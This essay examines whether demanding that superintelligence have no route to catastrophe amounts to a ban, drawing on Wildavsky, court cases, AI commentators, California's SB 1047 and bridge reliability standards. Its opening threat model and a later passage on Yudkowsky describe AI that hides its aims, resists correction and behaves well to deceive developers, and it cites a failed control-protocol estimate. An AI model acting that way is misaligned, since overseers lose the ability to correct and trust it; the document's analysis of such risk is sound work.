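# The objection that no technology or institution could meet a worst-case safety standard

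## What the objection says and which safety standards it compares

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some people who fear it think nobody should build it until its developers have shown that it cannot lead to catastrophe. A common answer is that nothing meets that standard. Engineers cannot rule out every way a bridge might fall, and no drug company or government could give an equivalent assurance about its own work, so anyone who demands it of AI is in effect asking for a ban. Before the dispute over AI, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used this argument against opponents of nuclear power in *Trial Without Error* (1979). The people who now apply it to AI are mostly optimists, who think advanced AI will probably go well under ordinary safety practice, whereas pessimists think it probably will not.

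Pessimists fear human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. They argue roughly as follows, though optimists dispute every step. Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and they cannot reliably confirm what goals a trained system has. Most goals a system might have would be easier to achieve if it stayed switched on, gathered resources and prevented people from correcting it. In a weak system this behavior is a nuisance, because people notice it and turn the system off. A superintelligence would by definition out-plan the people trying to stop it, and it could hide its aims until they could no longer do so, leaving them no chance to learn from the mistake.

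### Four standards and a footbridge

People who argue about whether something is safe enough often have different tests in mind. Four of them matter for the objection.

- Under a no-failure standard, a regulator permits a system only if its builders show that no route leads to the failure in question. A failure route is any sequence of events, however unlikely, by which the system could cause that failure.
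- Under a tolerable-risk standard, the builders must show that the probability of the failure lies below a stated limit.
- Under a benefit-risk standard, the regulator permits the system if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms.
- Under a track-record standard, good behaviour so far, in typical use, is enough.

Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a river and worries that it could collapse with people on it. Engineers estimate the chance of that at one in a million per year (an invented figure). The bridge would still not meet the no-failure standard, because the engineers would have to rule out a flood larger than any on record, a runaway barge, a weld flaw that inspectors missed, and a man with explosives. They can make each of these less likely, but they cannot show that none will ever happen, so the town could not build the bridge.

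If the town instead adopts a tolerable-risk standard with a limit of one in a hundred thousand per year, the bridge passes easily. It fails if the limit is one in ten million, but the engineers can then work on reducing the risk, for example by using heavier cables or placing the piers outside the shipping channel.

A benefit-risk standard weighs the bridge's benefits against its risks. Suppose people now cross on a road with no pavement, and traffic kills one of them every twenty years, or 0.05 deaths a year. If the footbridge has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a collapse that kills thirty people, it causes 0.00003 expected deaths a year. That is lower than the road's toll by a factor of more than 1,600, which favors the footbridge before construction costs are counted. An equally strong bridge to an empty island might not be justified, because it would benefit few people.

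A new bridge has no track record, and even twenty years without a collapse would be limited evidence of safety, because a big flood may not have come in that time. A bridge with a 14 percent chance of collapse each year would still survive twenty years about one time in twenty, so twenty years without a collapse cannot rule out a risk that large at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Real building rules come closest to the tolerable-risk standard, though they also give some weight to costs. The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes*, a summary of Europe's structural design rules, requires a structure to withstand the influences "likely to occur" during construction and use. Designers may aim for different levels of reliability depending on the consequences of failure, the public's aversion to it and the expense of reducing the risk. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions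 in COMAH*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and a middle region where a risk is tolerable only once the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

A very low limit can look like a no-failure standard. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's limit of one extra death in a million over a lifetime of exposure goes back to the Food and Drug Administration's search for a number essentially equivalent to zero. They point out that each of us runs about a one-in-a-million risk of dying every hour. A factory can meet such a strict limit and document that it has, but nobody can do that with a limit of zero.

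The choice of standard has decided at least one large court case. In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that a cancer-causing substance had no safe level of exposure unless one was clearly proved, which put the burden of proof on industry. On that basis OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that the agency first had to find a significant risk. In his view, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. This is a tolerable-risk standard, but it leaves the limit unspecified across the wide range between those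 two odds. Justice Lewis Powell, concurring, wanted the agency to show also that the costs were reasonable in relation to the benefits.

The justices were interpreting one statute, so their decision does not establish which standard is right in general. But Stevens noticed that OSHA had not fully followed its own presumption that only zero exposure is free of risk. That presumption implied a limit as close to zero as industry could manage. OSHA set the limit at one part per million, partly to spare employers from removing benzene at levels barely above what everyone breathes.

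### What a no-failure standard has to specify

"No route to failure" has to be made more specific before anyone can apply it as a test. Engineers had the same problem with "reliable". Tim Adams's *Reliability*, a short NASA guide, defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function, without failures, for a given period and under given conditions. Adams writes that a reliability statement is complete only when it has all four parts. Electropedia's *Reliability* entry, from the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, has nearly the same definition. A no-failure standard sets the probability of success at one, but somebody still has to decide which failure counts, under which conditions, and for how long.

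Whether a worst-case standard can be met depends greatly on which failure it rules out. An engineer might hope to show that a footbridge will hold any crowd that fits on it, but not that nobody will ever slip on its wet planks. The US Senate faced this problem in 1970, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in the benzene case. The draft of the Occupational Safety and Health Act called for standards assuring that no employee would suffer "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick asked, "How in the world are we ever going to live up to that?" and gave the example of mosquitoes in Florida. Congress changed "any" to "material" and limited the clause to toxic materials and harmful physical agents. The difference between standards is even larger for AI, because a chatbot that gives one patient one bad answer fails a standard of no harm to anyone, yet that answer may have no bearing on whether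 AI could cause a total loss.

A safety standard must also specify the conditions it covers. A bridge that can hold any crowd may still collapse if a barge hits it, so the town must decide whether the test includes barge collisions. For an AI system, the decision is whether the developer is responsible only for the uses it intended, or also for what happens when thieves copy the system or customers retrain it.

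The chance of failure also depends on the period considered. If the yearly chance of collapse is *p*, the chance of at least one collapse in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so one in a million per year becomes about one in ten thousand over a century. Even the ranking of two products can depend on the period. Adams compares two devices that both last 100 hours on average. For a ten-hour job, the first has a reliability of 0.905 and the second 0.988, because the second device's failures cluster around the average while the first's can come at any moment. For jobs longer than roughly 120 hours, the same formulas give the opposite ranking. European designers set the period by assuming a design working life. A standard for AI that covers "ever" also covers every successor that people build with the system's help.

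The strength of the objection depends on the standard. It holds easily against a standard that rules out any harm, in any circumstances, for all time. It is harder to sustain against a standard that rules out only total loss, because most of the things people rely on could not cause a total loss and so would meet the standard.

### The argument and its two readings

Set out in steps, the objection is this:

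1. Pessimists require AI to meet a no-failure standard.
2. Nothing people rely on meets a no-failure standard.
3. To make an unmeetable condition a requirement is to impose a ban.
4. Such a ban costs more than it saves.

Therefore pessimists should drop the standard.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. We can check whether pessimists ask for a worst-case standard by reading what they have written, and whether anything meets it by examining bridges, medicines and institutions. Whether an unmeetable standard amounts to a ban depends partly on what "ban" means and partly on whether the standard is impossible to meet or only unmet so far. The claim about trade-offs depends on how likely a total loss is, and people who put that chance at one in five will disagree with those who put it at one in a million.

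The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because it rules out only the no-failure standard. A pessimist who gives up that standard can still choose from three others, and could ask developers to show that the chance of a total loss is below, say, one in a million. If developers cannot show that either, AI stays forbidden.

Optimists use the argument in two ways that are easily confused. One is a reductio, an argument that refutes a principle by drawing an absurd consequence from it. If the no-failure standard is applied evenly, it forbids bridges, vaccines and town councils as well as AI. Hardly anyone accepts that, so, the argument goes, the standard must be wrong. This reasoning depends almost entirely on the claim that nothing meets the standard and the assumption that it should apply equally to everything. Someone who can identify a relevant difference between a bridge collapse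 and the end of humanity can hold AI to the standard and exempt bridges.

The objection's other use is to accuse the standard's proponents of presenting a ban as a test. On this reading, they know or ought to know that no evidence could ever satisfy them, and they speak of safety because "show us it is safe" is easier to defend than "never". The accusation would stand even if a few other technologies happened to pass. But it concerns the proponents' candour and leaves open whether a ban would be a good idea. A pessimist who openly wants a ban can concede the point and lose very little, and the two sides then have only the ban's drawbacks left to argue about.

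### Wildavsky's letter after Three Mile Island

Both readings appear in a letter Wildavsky wrote to the editor of *American Scientist* four days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979. He was defending his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", which the accident seemed to have refuted. His seven-page draft survives among the papers of the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

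He argued against a rule he called "trial without error", which forbids any trial that lacks a guarantee against error. He said people learn by making mistakes and correcting them, both in science and in democracy, where the point of elections is to let voters remove bad leaders. People who must know how an action will turn out before they take it can't do anything new. The first models of any machine are rarely reliable, and engineers can learn from their faults only if someone builds them.

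Wildavsky then made both the reductio and the accusation in a single sentence. He wrote that imposing the rule would stop nuclear power, "which it is intended to do", along with all other new activities and many old ones. The steam engine, he wrote, "would never have survived such a test". He gave no historical evidence for this, though early boiler makers could hardly have promised that no boiler would burst. He put the accusation as a pun: "Trial without error is no trial at all; it is a Kangaroo Court". In his view, opponents of nuclear power started from the premise that it should be prohibited and chose a standard to suit. But he neither named nor quoted any of these opponents in the letter, so readers have to take the charge of bad faith on trust.

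An argument about cost also supports the reductio, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Proving that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because the builder has to rule out an endless series of hypotheticals. Wildavsky thought the expense would itself create danger. Small firms could not afford it, and a few large organisations would take over. An unforeseen harm would then strike a society that had concentrated its risks and spent the resources it needed for recovery.

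He also argued against readers who only wanted to err on the side of caution. A proper risk assessment already weights each outcome by how bad it is, he said, so adding more caution afterward counts that badness twice.

The Three Mile Island accident fits Wildavsky's account fairly well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes it as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, reports no detectable health effects from its small radioactive releases, and credits it with sweeping changes in operator training and emergency planning. This is trial and error as Wildavsky described it, and it depended on people surviving to make those changes. He still wanted some foresight, but would guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils rather than all of them. A pessimist about AI can accept that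 standard and rank a total loss as the most important evil to guard against.

### *Searching for Safety* and the move to AI

Wildavsky expanded the letter into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988). This time he named a proponent of trial without error, David W. Pearce, who wanted to keep technologies off the market until someone had solved the problems they create. That is a milder demand than a guarantee against every error. The book repeats the letter's point that people who must know every outcome in advance cannot act, and calls this the rule's direct effect. It adds an indirect effect: when trials become expensive, people make fewer of them, and old hazards go on doing harm that a new technology might have reduced. Premise 4, the claim that a ban does more harm than it prevents, grew out of this indirect effect.

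Wildavsky proposed a benefit-risk standard in place of trial without error. Short's (1990) review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, quotes the line "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm,' should be the criterion of choice." Wildavsky made an exception for dangers that people can predict well and know how to address, for which he thought prevention was the better strategy. Everywhere else he preferred resilience, the capacity to recover from harm. Walter Olson's review in Reason, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, took the main lesson to be that trial without error places "insuperable demands" on what regulators would have to know.

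Short, a sociologist, found much of this persuasive but some of it reckless. Wildavsky had argued that because society grows safer even as new hazards appear, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that public health improved partly because governments looked for them. He also thought that Wildavsky, by adding up benefits and harms across a whole society, gave too little attention to who receives each.

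Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" may be the most important passage for AI. It holds that the stability of a whole depends on its parts taking risks. When one firm fails, for example, other firms can learn from it. The rule assumes that the damage stays within the part, but a total loss is by definition damage to the whole. Superintelligence also doesn't fit neatly under Wildavsky's exception for predictable dangers, because it is hard to predict and nobody is sure what to do about it. In his scheme, those conditions favor resilience, but resilience is useless against a loss from which no one recovers.

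Opponents of AI regulation have nevertheless adopted the argument almost unchanged. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used the book to argue against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed; AEI (2024) objected to the belief that a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes the book against a Hawaii bill that would have required "affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers. The magazine interprets the precautionary principle, on which the bill relied, as a duty to prove that a product will never harm anyone anywhere, and sums it up as "Never do anything for the first time." The bill's wording is narrower. It refers to a "substantial possible risk" and to preventing "potentially severe societal-scale risks and harms", but does not specify the failure,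 the conditions or the period. The article ends by endorsing a proposal from Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, to treat algorithms as innocent until proven guilty and to rely on "actual evidence of harm". This proposal is close to a track-record standard and moves the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator.

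## Who demands that AI have no route to catastrophe

Wildavsky accused the opponents of nuclear power of demanding a guarantee against every error, but his letter quoted none of them. The same charge is easier to check when it is made against pessimists about AI, because they have written and spoken at length about what would satisfy them. Their answers differ widely. One says that safety would require software that never makes a mistake, and another has said he would settle for slightly better than even odds of avoiding a billion deaths.

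### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to demanding the no-failure standard. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks him how likely superintelligence is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy replies that this amounts to asking whether developers can create "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and then keep it free of bugs for a century or more. He calls this a "perpetual safety machine" and considers it as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He adds that the victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password and credit card and move on, but nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

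Fridman objected that a system doing something its developers did not intend is a long way from a system killing billions of people. This is fair, because "zero bugs" is a much stronger condition than "no total loss", and most bugs threaten nobody's life. Yampolskiy answered that damage grows with capability. In his view, today's language models fail all the time and do limited harm only because their capabilities are limited. He also said that defenders have an infinite surface to protect, while an attacker needs only one exploit. That supports his case if someone is searching for the one bug that matters, whether a malicious user or the system itself. Otherwise, he would still have to explain why an arbitrary bug should end in catastrophe.

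Yampolskiy had not softened his position by September 2026. He told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that the machine must never make a mistake, however far it improves itself, whoever interacts with it, and even if someone hacks it. This is about as strict as a safety standard can get, because a single mistake at any time counts as a failure. Hagens suggested that "safer" must then be like "half pregnant", and Yampolskiy granted only that safer systems provide more time. He concluded, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban."

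He wants to ban general superintelligence but keep narrow tools, such as a model that only predicts how proteins fold. He said developers can list the mistakes a flight-booking program might make and test for each one, but nobody can list what a system capable of discovering new physics might do.

Yampolskiy describes what controlling AI would require, says that nobody can achieve it, and asks for a ban on that ground. When Hagens brought up Yampolskiy's estimate of a more than 99 percent chance of extinction, Yampolskiy said the number merely stood for the impossibility of the task. Wildavsky's accusation that opponents disguise a ban as a test doesn't fit him, because he asks for the ban outright. The reductio, that no technology or institution could meet the standard, fits him better, since he agrees that no software is safe and that no human ever has been. He replies that humans are roughly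 equal in power and can restrain one another.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on provable safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their view of superintelligence, but they don't demand a guarantee of safety and say they "approve of society taking justified risks." On the book's website, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof describes an idealised system and the real one may behave differently. Their example is an attack on computer memory that works despite a proof that it can't. They add that a proof would probably not be worth producing even if someone could do it, which is close to Wildavsky's argument.

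Yudkowsky and Soares object to superintelligence because they think building it with present knowledge would probably end in disaster. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, not one with a faulty seatbelt. A system that will probably kill everyone exceeds any risk limit a regulator would consider tolerable, so they don't need a stricter standard. Most optimists dispute their estimate, but pointing out that bridges also carry some risk is not an argument against it.

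Yudkowsky had already named a level of risk he would accept in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to kill everyone. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some "pivotal" feat of engineering if the chance of its killing more than a billion people was below fifty percent. He thought anyone who could achieve that could probably get the chance below five percent with slightly more effort, because practically all the difficulty lay in moving away from near-certain death. He wrote that anybody who attributed a stricter demand to him had "failed at reading comprehension". He also considered the problem solvable, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence (one that does not turn against them) in six months.

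No regulator would license a footbridge on those terms, but Yudkowsky was not proposing a licensing rule. He assumed that if the first group to reach AGI held back, others would build a lethal system within a few years, and the pivotal feat he had in mind would stop them. Someone who expects everyone to die otherwise may well accept a risk to a billion lives. If governments could reliably halt development instead, he could ask for far better odds without contradicting himself. His figure is good evidence that he doesn't demand certainty, but it is a poor guide to the limit he would set in law.

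### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most widely signed demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which appeared on 22 October 2025 and was covered under headlines such as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. In a single sentence, the signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is strong "buy-in" from the public.

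This wording gives no probability, list of failures or time period. "Will be done safely" could mean that nothing can go wrong, or only that the danger is small enough to accept. The condition is a consensus among scientists, so in practice the standard would be whatever they meant by "safely" when they agreed. Structural engineers broadly agree that modern bridges are safe, even though they know that one can fall. Public buy-in isn't a safety standard, because voters could reject a system that every expert considered harmless.

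The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the signers, took the sentence to mean that nobody should build superintelligence until there is very little chance that it would kill everyone or take the future out of human hands. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he asked for the risk to fall far below its present level, but not to vanish ("Not zero", he wrote). He doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thought people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things, because not building superintelligence has big downsides. He therefore holds a tolerable-risk standard and sets the limit partly by considering the benefits.

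The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, has a wider range of views. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and said it only required adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, set a much harder goal, saying scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". Read literally, this is a no-failure standard that rules out far more than a total loss, including a swindler using a chatbot to cheat one pensioner. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, wanted no release until developers know that the technology "cannot escape human control". People speak loosely in press releases,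 so these remarks are only weak evidence of what the speakers would require, but they show that optimists didn't invent the demand.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, saw the same demand in the statement itself. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply written "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the "until proven safe" part ("proven" was his own word) because he could not see how research would proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed that the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, thinking mainly of public buy-in and the moral panics that tend to follow new inventions, asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the two criteria.

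### What Tegmark asked for and what Ball heard

In November 2025, Ball debated the matter with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the president of the Future of Life Institute, on a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. In Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark asks for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He uses two standards without distinguishing them, and neither requires that failure be impossible. In his opening statement he wants developers to satisfy independent scientists that benefits outweigh harms. A few minutes later he wants them to demonstrate "that the harms are small enough to be acceptable". As an example of the second standard, he says that a nuclear power company must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building.

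Ball replied that regulators don't generally make anyone "prove a negative". He said the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't require proof that a plane won't crash, but it does require affirmative statements about the plane's parts, such as that a jet engine's turbines have a certain chemistry and meet a certain technical standard. Tegmark agreed with all of this. He said that at the top level the government wants to know something like the average number of flight hours until a failure, and companies can reach that figure however they like.

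At this stage the two men hardly disagreed about aviation, and when Ball complained about having to prove a negative, he was objecting to a demand that Tegmark had not made. Ball then made a stronger point by asking what the affirmative statements would be for an inherently general system. An engine has one job, and engineers know most of the ways it can fail, but nobody has such a list for an AI that can do almost anything. Ball allowed that someone might formulate a requirement about existential risk, but he expected politics to widen it until a model could fail for causing job losses and threatened industries could use the regulator to block their competitors.

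He was not against every test. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He said he wouldn't support that law, but its results wouldn't worry him because he expected a nine-to-nothing vote on a model like GPT-7. He also said he might have been open to a statement about which guarantees AI companies should be able to give based on empirical evaluations.

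Ball and Tegmark disagree in large part because they differ on how likely disaster is. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at something like 0.01 percent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if governments impose nothing like an FDA. Ball's figure is one in ten thousand in total, not per year, so by his estimate AI would meet even Tegmark's limit for reactors. By Tegmark's estimate, AI would exceed that limit about two-thousandfold if the danger were spread evenly over ten years. Tegmark would presumably want a tighter limit for human extinction than for a meltdown. But Ball's number was a judgement, and a regulator of the kind Tegmark wants would ask for a calculation. Ball did not say how a developer could supply one, and he had argued earlier in the debate that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building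 at least large parts of it.

### California's SB 1047

A law has to specify what it requires, so the charge is easier to check against a bill than against a podcast. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, or to expensive modifications of such models. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and disasters of similar gravity. These harms are all far less severe than a total loss.

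Opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, said it demanded the impossible. According to the Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), they commonly claimed developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that "every possible use" of a model would be free of catastrophic harm. A group of Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible", and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that coders and entrepreneurs would have to predict every possible use of their models. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, wrote that developers would have to "imagine every conceivable negative outcome" of anyone's use of their tool, or face a perjury charge.

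The bill's text in June 2024, reproduced in full in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1047* (2024), did not support this. The bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This is a tolerable-risk standard without a number, much like the "significant risk" that the Supreme Court required in the benzene case. Chamber of Progress wrote that every developer of a covered model must affirm that it "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. In the June text, the words "reasonable assurance that" preceded this phrase, and the clause applied only to developers who wanted an optional exemption from the bill's other duties.

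Critics had a better case against two of the details, and one was the timing of the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers had to claim it before training a model, but could only learn what the model could do by training and testing it, which the Chamber called a "perpetual catch-22". The committee agreed that assessing a model before it exists made little sense, and deleted the exemption. The Chamber had also said that the rule would prevent developers from training frontier models altogether. That was an exaggeration, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model under a written safety protocol.

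The other detail concerned responsibility for a model that someone else retrained after its release. The original developer stayed responsible unless the retraining used a very large amount of computing power, which the committee's analysis put at nearly a third of what the original training took. The analysis expressed doubt that any developer could guarantee safety across all retraining below that threshold. By one leaked estimate, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words in which developers measure text). OpenAI itself says that its models begin to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 new examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million. The requirement looked moderate but could have been very hard to meet, because it made developers answer for retraining that other people controlled. The committee's amendments allowed a new state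 agency to adjust the threshold from 2027.

The bill changed again before it passed in August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) requires developers to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This replaced "reasonable assurance", which concerned how confident anyone could be that the model was safe, with a standard for the developer's conduct. A developer who took every sensible precaution and still caused a disaster would not have broken the duty. Legislators also dropped the penalty of perjury. Brookings thought the new wording probably meant less rigour but more legal certainty, since courts have hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care. It also thought the misreading of "reasonable assurance" had likely contributed to its removal. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz, who supported the bill,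 said nobody would have to "prove" anything or fully prevent all harms.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argues that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Neither reason depends on the claim that the bill required developers to guarantee the impossible, and the first suggests that the bill covered too little.

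### Generous limits and unacceptable evidence

The claim that pessimists require AI to meet a no-failure standard is therefore true of Yampolskiy, and of Bengio and Wolfsthal if one takes their press remarks at face value. It misdescribes Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz, Tegmark and SB 1047. The October 2025 statement is too vague to classify, which is partly why Ball and Mowshowitz read it so differently.

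Optimists reply that the wording of a standard matters less than the evidence its defenders will accept. Suppose the town council allows its footbridge a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of collapse each year, but refuses to look at load tests, computer models or the record of similar bridges. The engineers are then no better off than under a no-failure standard.

This rejoinder has some force against Yudkowsky. He asks only for better than even odds, but in *AGI Ruin* he also argues that good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a dangerous one will behave. His reasons are that developers have to train a system at a level where its mistakes are survivable and then rely on the results at a level where they aren't, and that a sufficiently capable system might behave well to deceive its makers. A company that wanted to show him that the risk was 40 percent would therefore struggle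 to find evidence he trusted. He does say it could help if researchers foresaw the problems of later systems, provoked them early in the laboratory and solved them there, but he thinks this would be hard to do for every problem that matters. He would presumably add that the evidence is missing because the science is immature, and that its absence wasn't his reason for choosing the standard.

The objection has less force against Tegmark, because he says what he wants to see, which is a quantitative case that independent experts have checked. He told Ball that he and three graduate students had attempted such a calculation for a popular proposal, in which people use AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92 percent of the time. A better method of control could in principle fail less often. Ball was asking whether any such number would deserve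 trust for a system as general as superintelligence, and Tegmark did not fully answer. The objection fails against the final version of SB 1047, because developers would have written their own safety protocols and chosen their own tests.

Optimists would do better to say that many pessimists require evidence nobody can yet produce. That description fits Yudkowsky and probably Tegmark as well as Yampolskiy, without misstating anyone's position. It also weakens the optimists' comparison with bridges, because bridge engineers can usually produce the evidence that a tolerable-risk standard requires.

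## Whether bridges, drugs and software meet a no-failure standard

Bridge engineers can produce such evidence because they don't have to show that a bridge will never fall. The American rules for new highway bridges instead set a target for a measure called the reliability index, which compares the spare strength of a girder or other part with the uncertainty about its strength and load.

### The reliability index for bridges

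Two girders made from the same drawing differ slightly in strength, and nobody knows the heaviest traffic that will ever stand on them. Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a manual from California's transport department, represents both quantities as bell curves. If *R* is the average strength, *Q* the average load, and *s* and *t* their standard deviations, the reliability index is

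β = (*R* − *Q*) / √(*s*² + *t*²)

The girder fails if the load exceeds its strength. Suppose its strength averages 170 tonnes with a standard deviation of 16, and the heaviest load in the bridge's lifetime averages 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 12 (invented figures). The index is then 70 divided by 20, or 3.5, which implies a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000. If the designers raise the average strength to 180 tonnes, the index becomes 4 and the probability drops to about 3 in 100,000. Adding more steel would lower the calculated risk further but never to zero, because the tail of a bell curve never reaches zero.

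The real target is also 3.5. It comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the national design rules. The 2 in 10,000 figure applies to one part of the bridge over a 75-year design life, and AASHTO (2010) converts it to about 2.7 in a million per year. In ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), a column in a bridge magazine, the engineer Dennis Mertz explains that a whole bridge is usually safer, because when one girder starts to give way, the deck passes its load to the others.

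Earlier designers used safety factors that, according to Mertz, the code writers had chosen subjectively. When AASHTO wanted a target in the late 1980s, researchers calculated the reliability index that the old rules had produced in about 200 representative bridges. The average was about 3.5, so AASHTO required new bridges to match it. Some short bridges had an index as low as 1.5, or roughly 6 chances in 100 that a part would fail, and nobody considered them unsafe. Mertz concluded that the level of safety was "still relatively subjective".

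The bridge target is therefore a tolerable-risk standard based on a track record. Engineers knew that few bridges built under the old rules had fallen, and they chose a limit that kept collapses rare. Anyone who sets a limit for superintelligence will have no earlier superintelligences to base it on.

The index covers ordinary variation in loads and materials but not serious design mistakes, which can also make bridges collapse. Mertz was writing after the 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which killed 13 people. Federal investigators traced it to connecting plates that the designers had made too thin. Caltrans values the index mainly for comparing groups of bridges, which is a safer use than forecasting how many will collapse.

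### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and much of the bridge fell into the river. Six road workers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the ship's first loss of power to a badly placed label, a plastic band that kept a signal wire from going all the way into its socket. The wire came loose, a circuit breaker opened, and the ship lost the pumps for steering and for cooling its engine, which then shut down. The crew had set the breakers to manual, so restoring power took 58 seconds instead of 10. A second blackout followed because two generators were getting their fuel through a pump that could not restart by itself. The pier stood only 200 feet from the edge of the channel.

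To meet a no-failure standard, the designers of a bridge that opened in 1977 would have had to rule out a misplaced label on a ship built decades later. They could have tried to make the pier strong enough for any ship, but ships kept growing. In 1980, a container ship that displaced about a tenth as much as the *Dali* lost its steering and hit the same pier. The fender around the pier stopped the ship, and the bridge suffered only minor damage.

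AASHTO has a separate limit for this danger, which engineers check with a formula for the yearly frequency of collapse:

AF = *N* × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships that pass in a year. PA is the chance that a ship strays off course, PG the chance that a straying ship hits a pier, and PC the chance that the hit brings the bridge down. PF lowers the result where barriers or land would stop the ship first. The engineers repeat the calculation for each pier and each class of ship, and add up the results.

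The Federal Highway Administration's slides *NTSB Francis Scott Key Bridge Investigation Urgent Recommendations* give the usual starting values. The base chance that a ship strays is 0.00006 per passage, before corrections for bends, currents and traffic. Ocean-going ships passed under the Key Bridge 3,775 times in 2023, which at the base rate means one straying ship every four or five years. Most of them would do no harm. The probability of collapse (PC) is zero if a pier can withstand the full force of the impact, and about 1 in 18 if it has half the necessary strength.

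The limit for an ordinary bridge is one collapse in 1,000 years. The limit for a critical bridge, such as the Key Bridge, is one in 10,000, the same figure as the reactor meltdown limit that Tegmark cited. NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) notes that a bridge below the limit is not guaranteed to stay standing. The NTSB calculated a yearly collapse frequency of 0.002921 for the Key Bridge, almost 30 times the limit for critical bridges. Nearly all of this risk came from the two piers beside the shipping channel.

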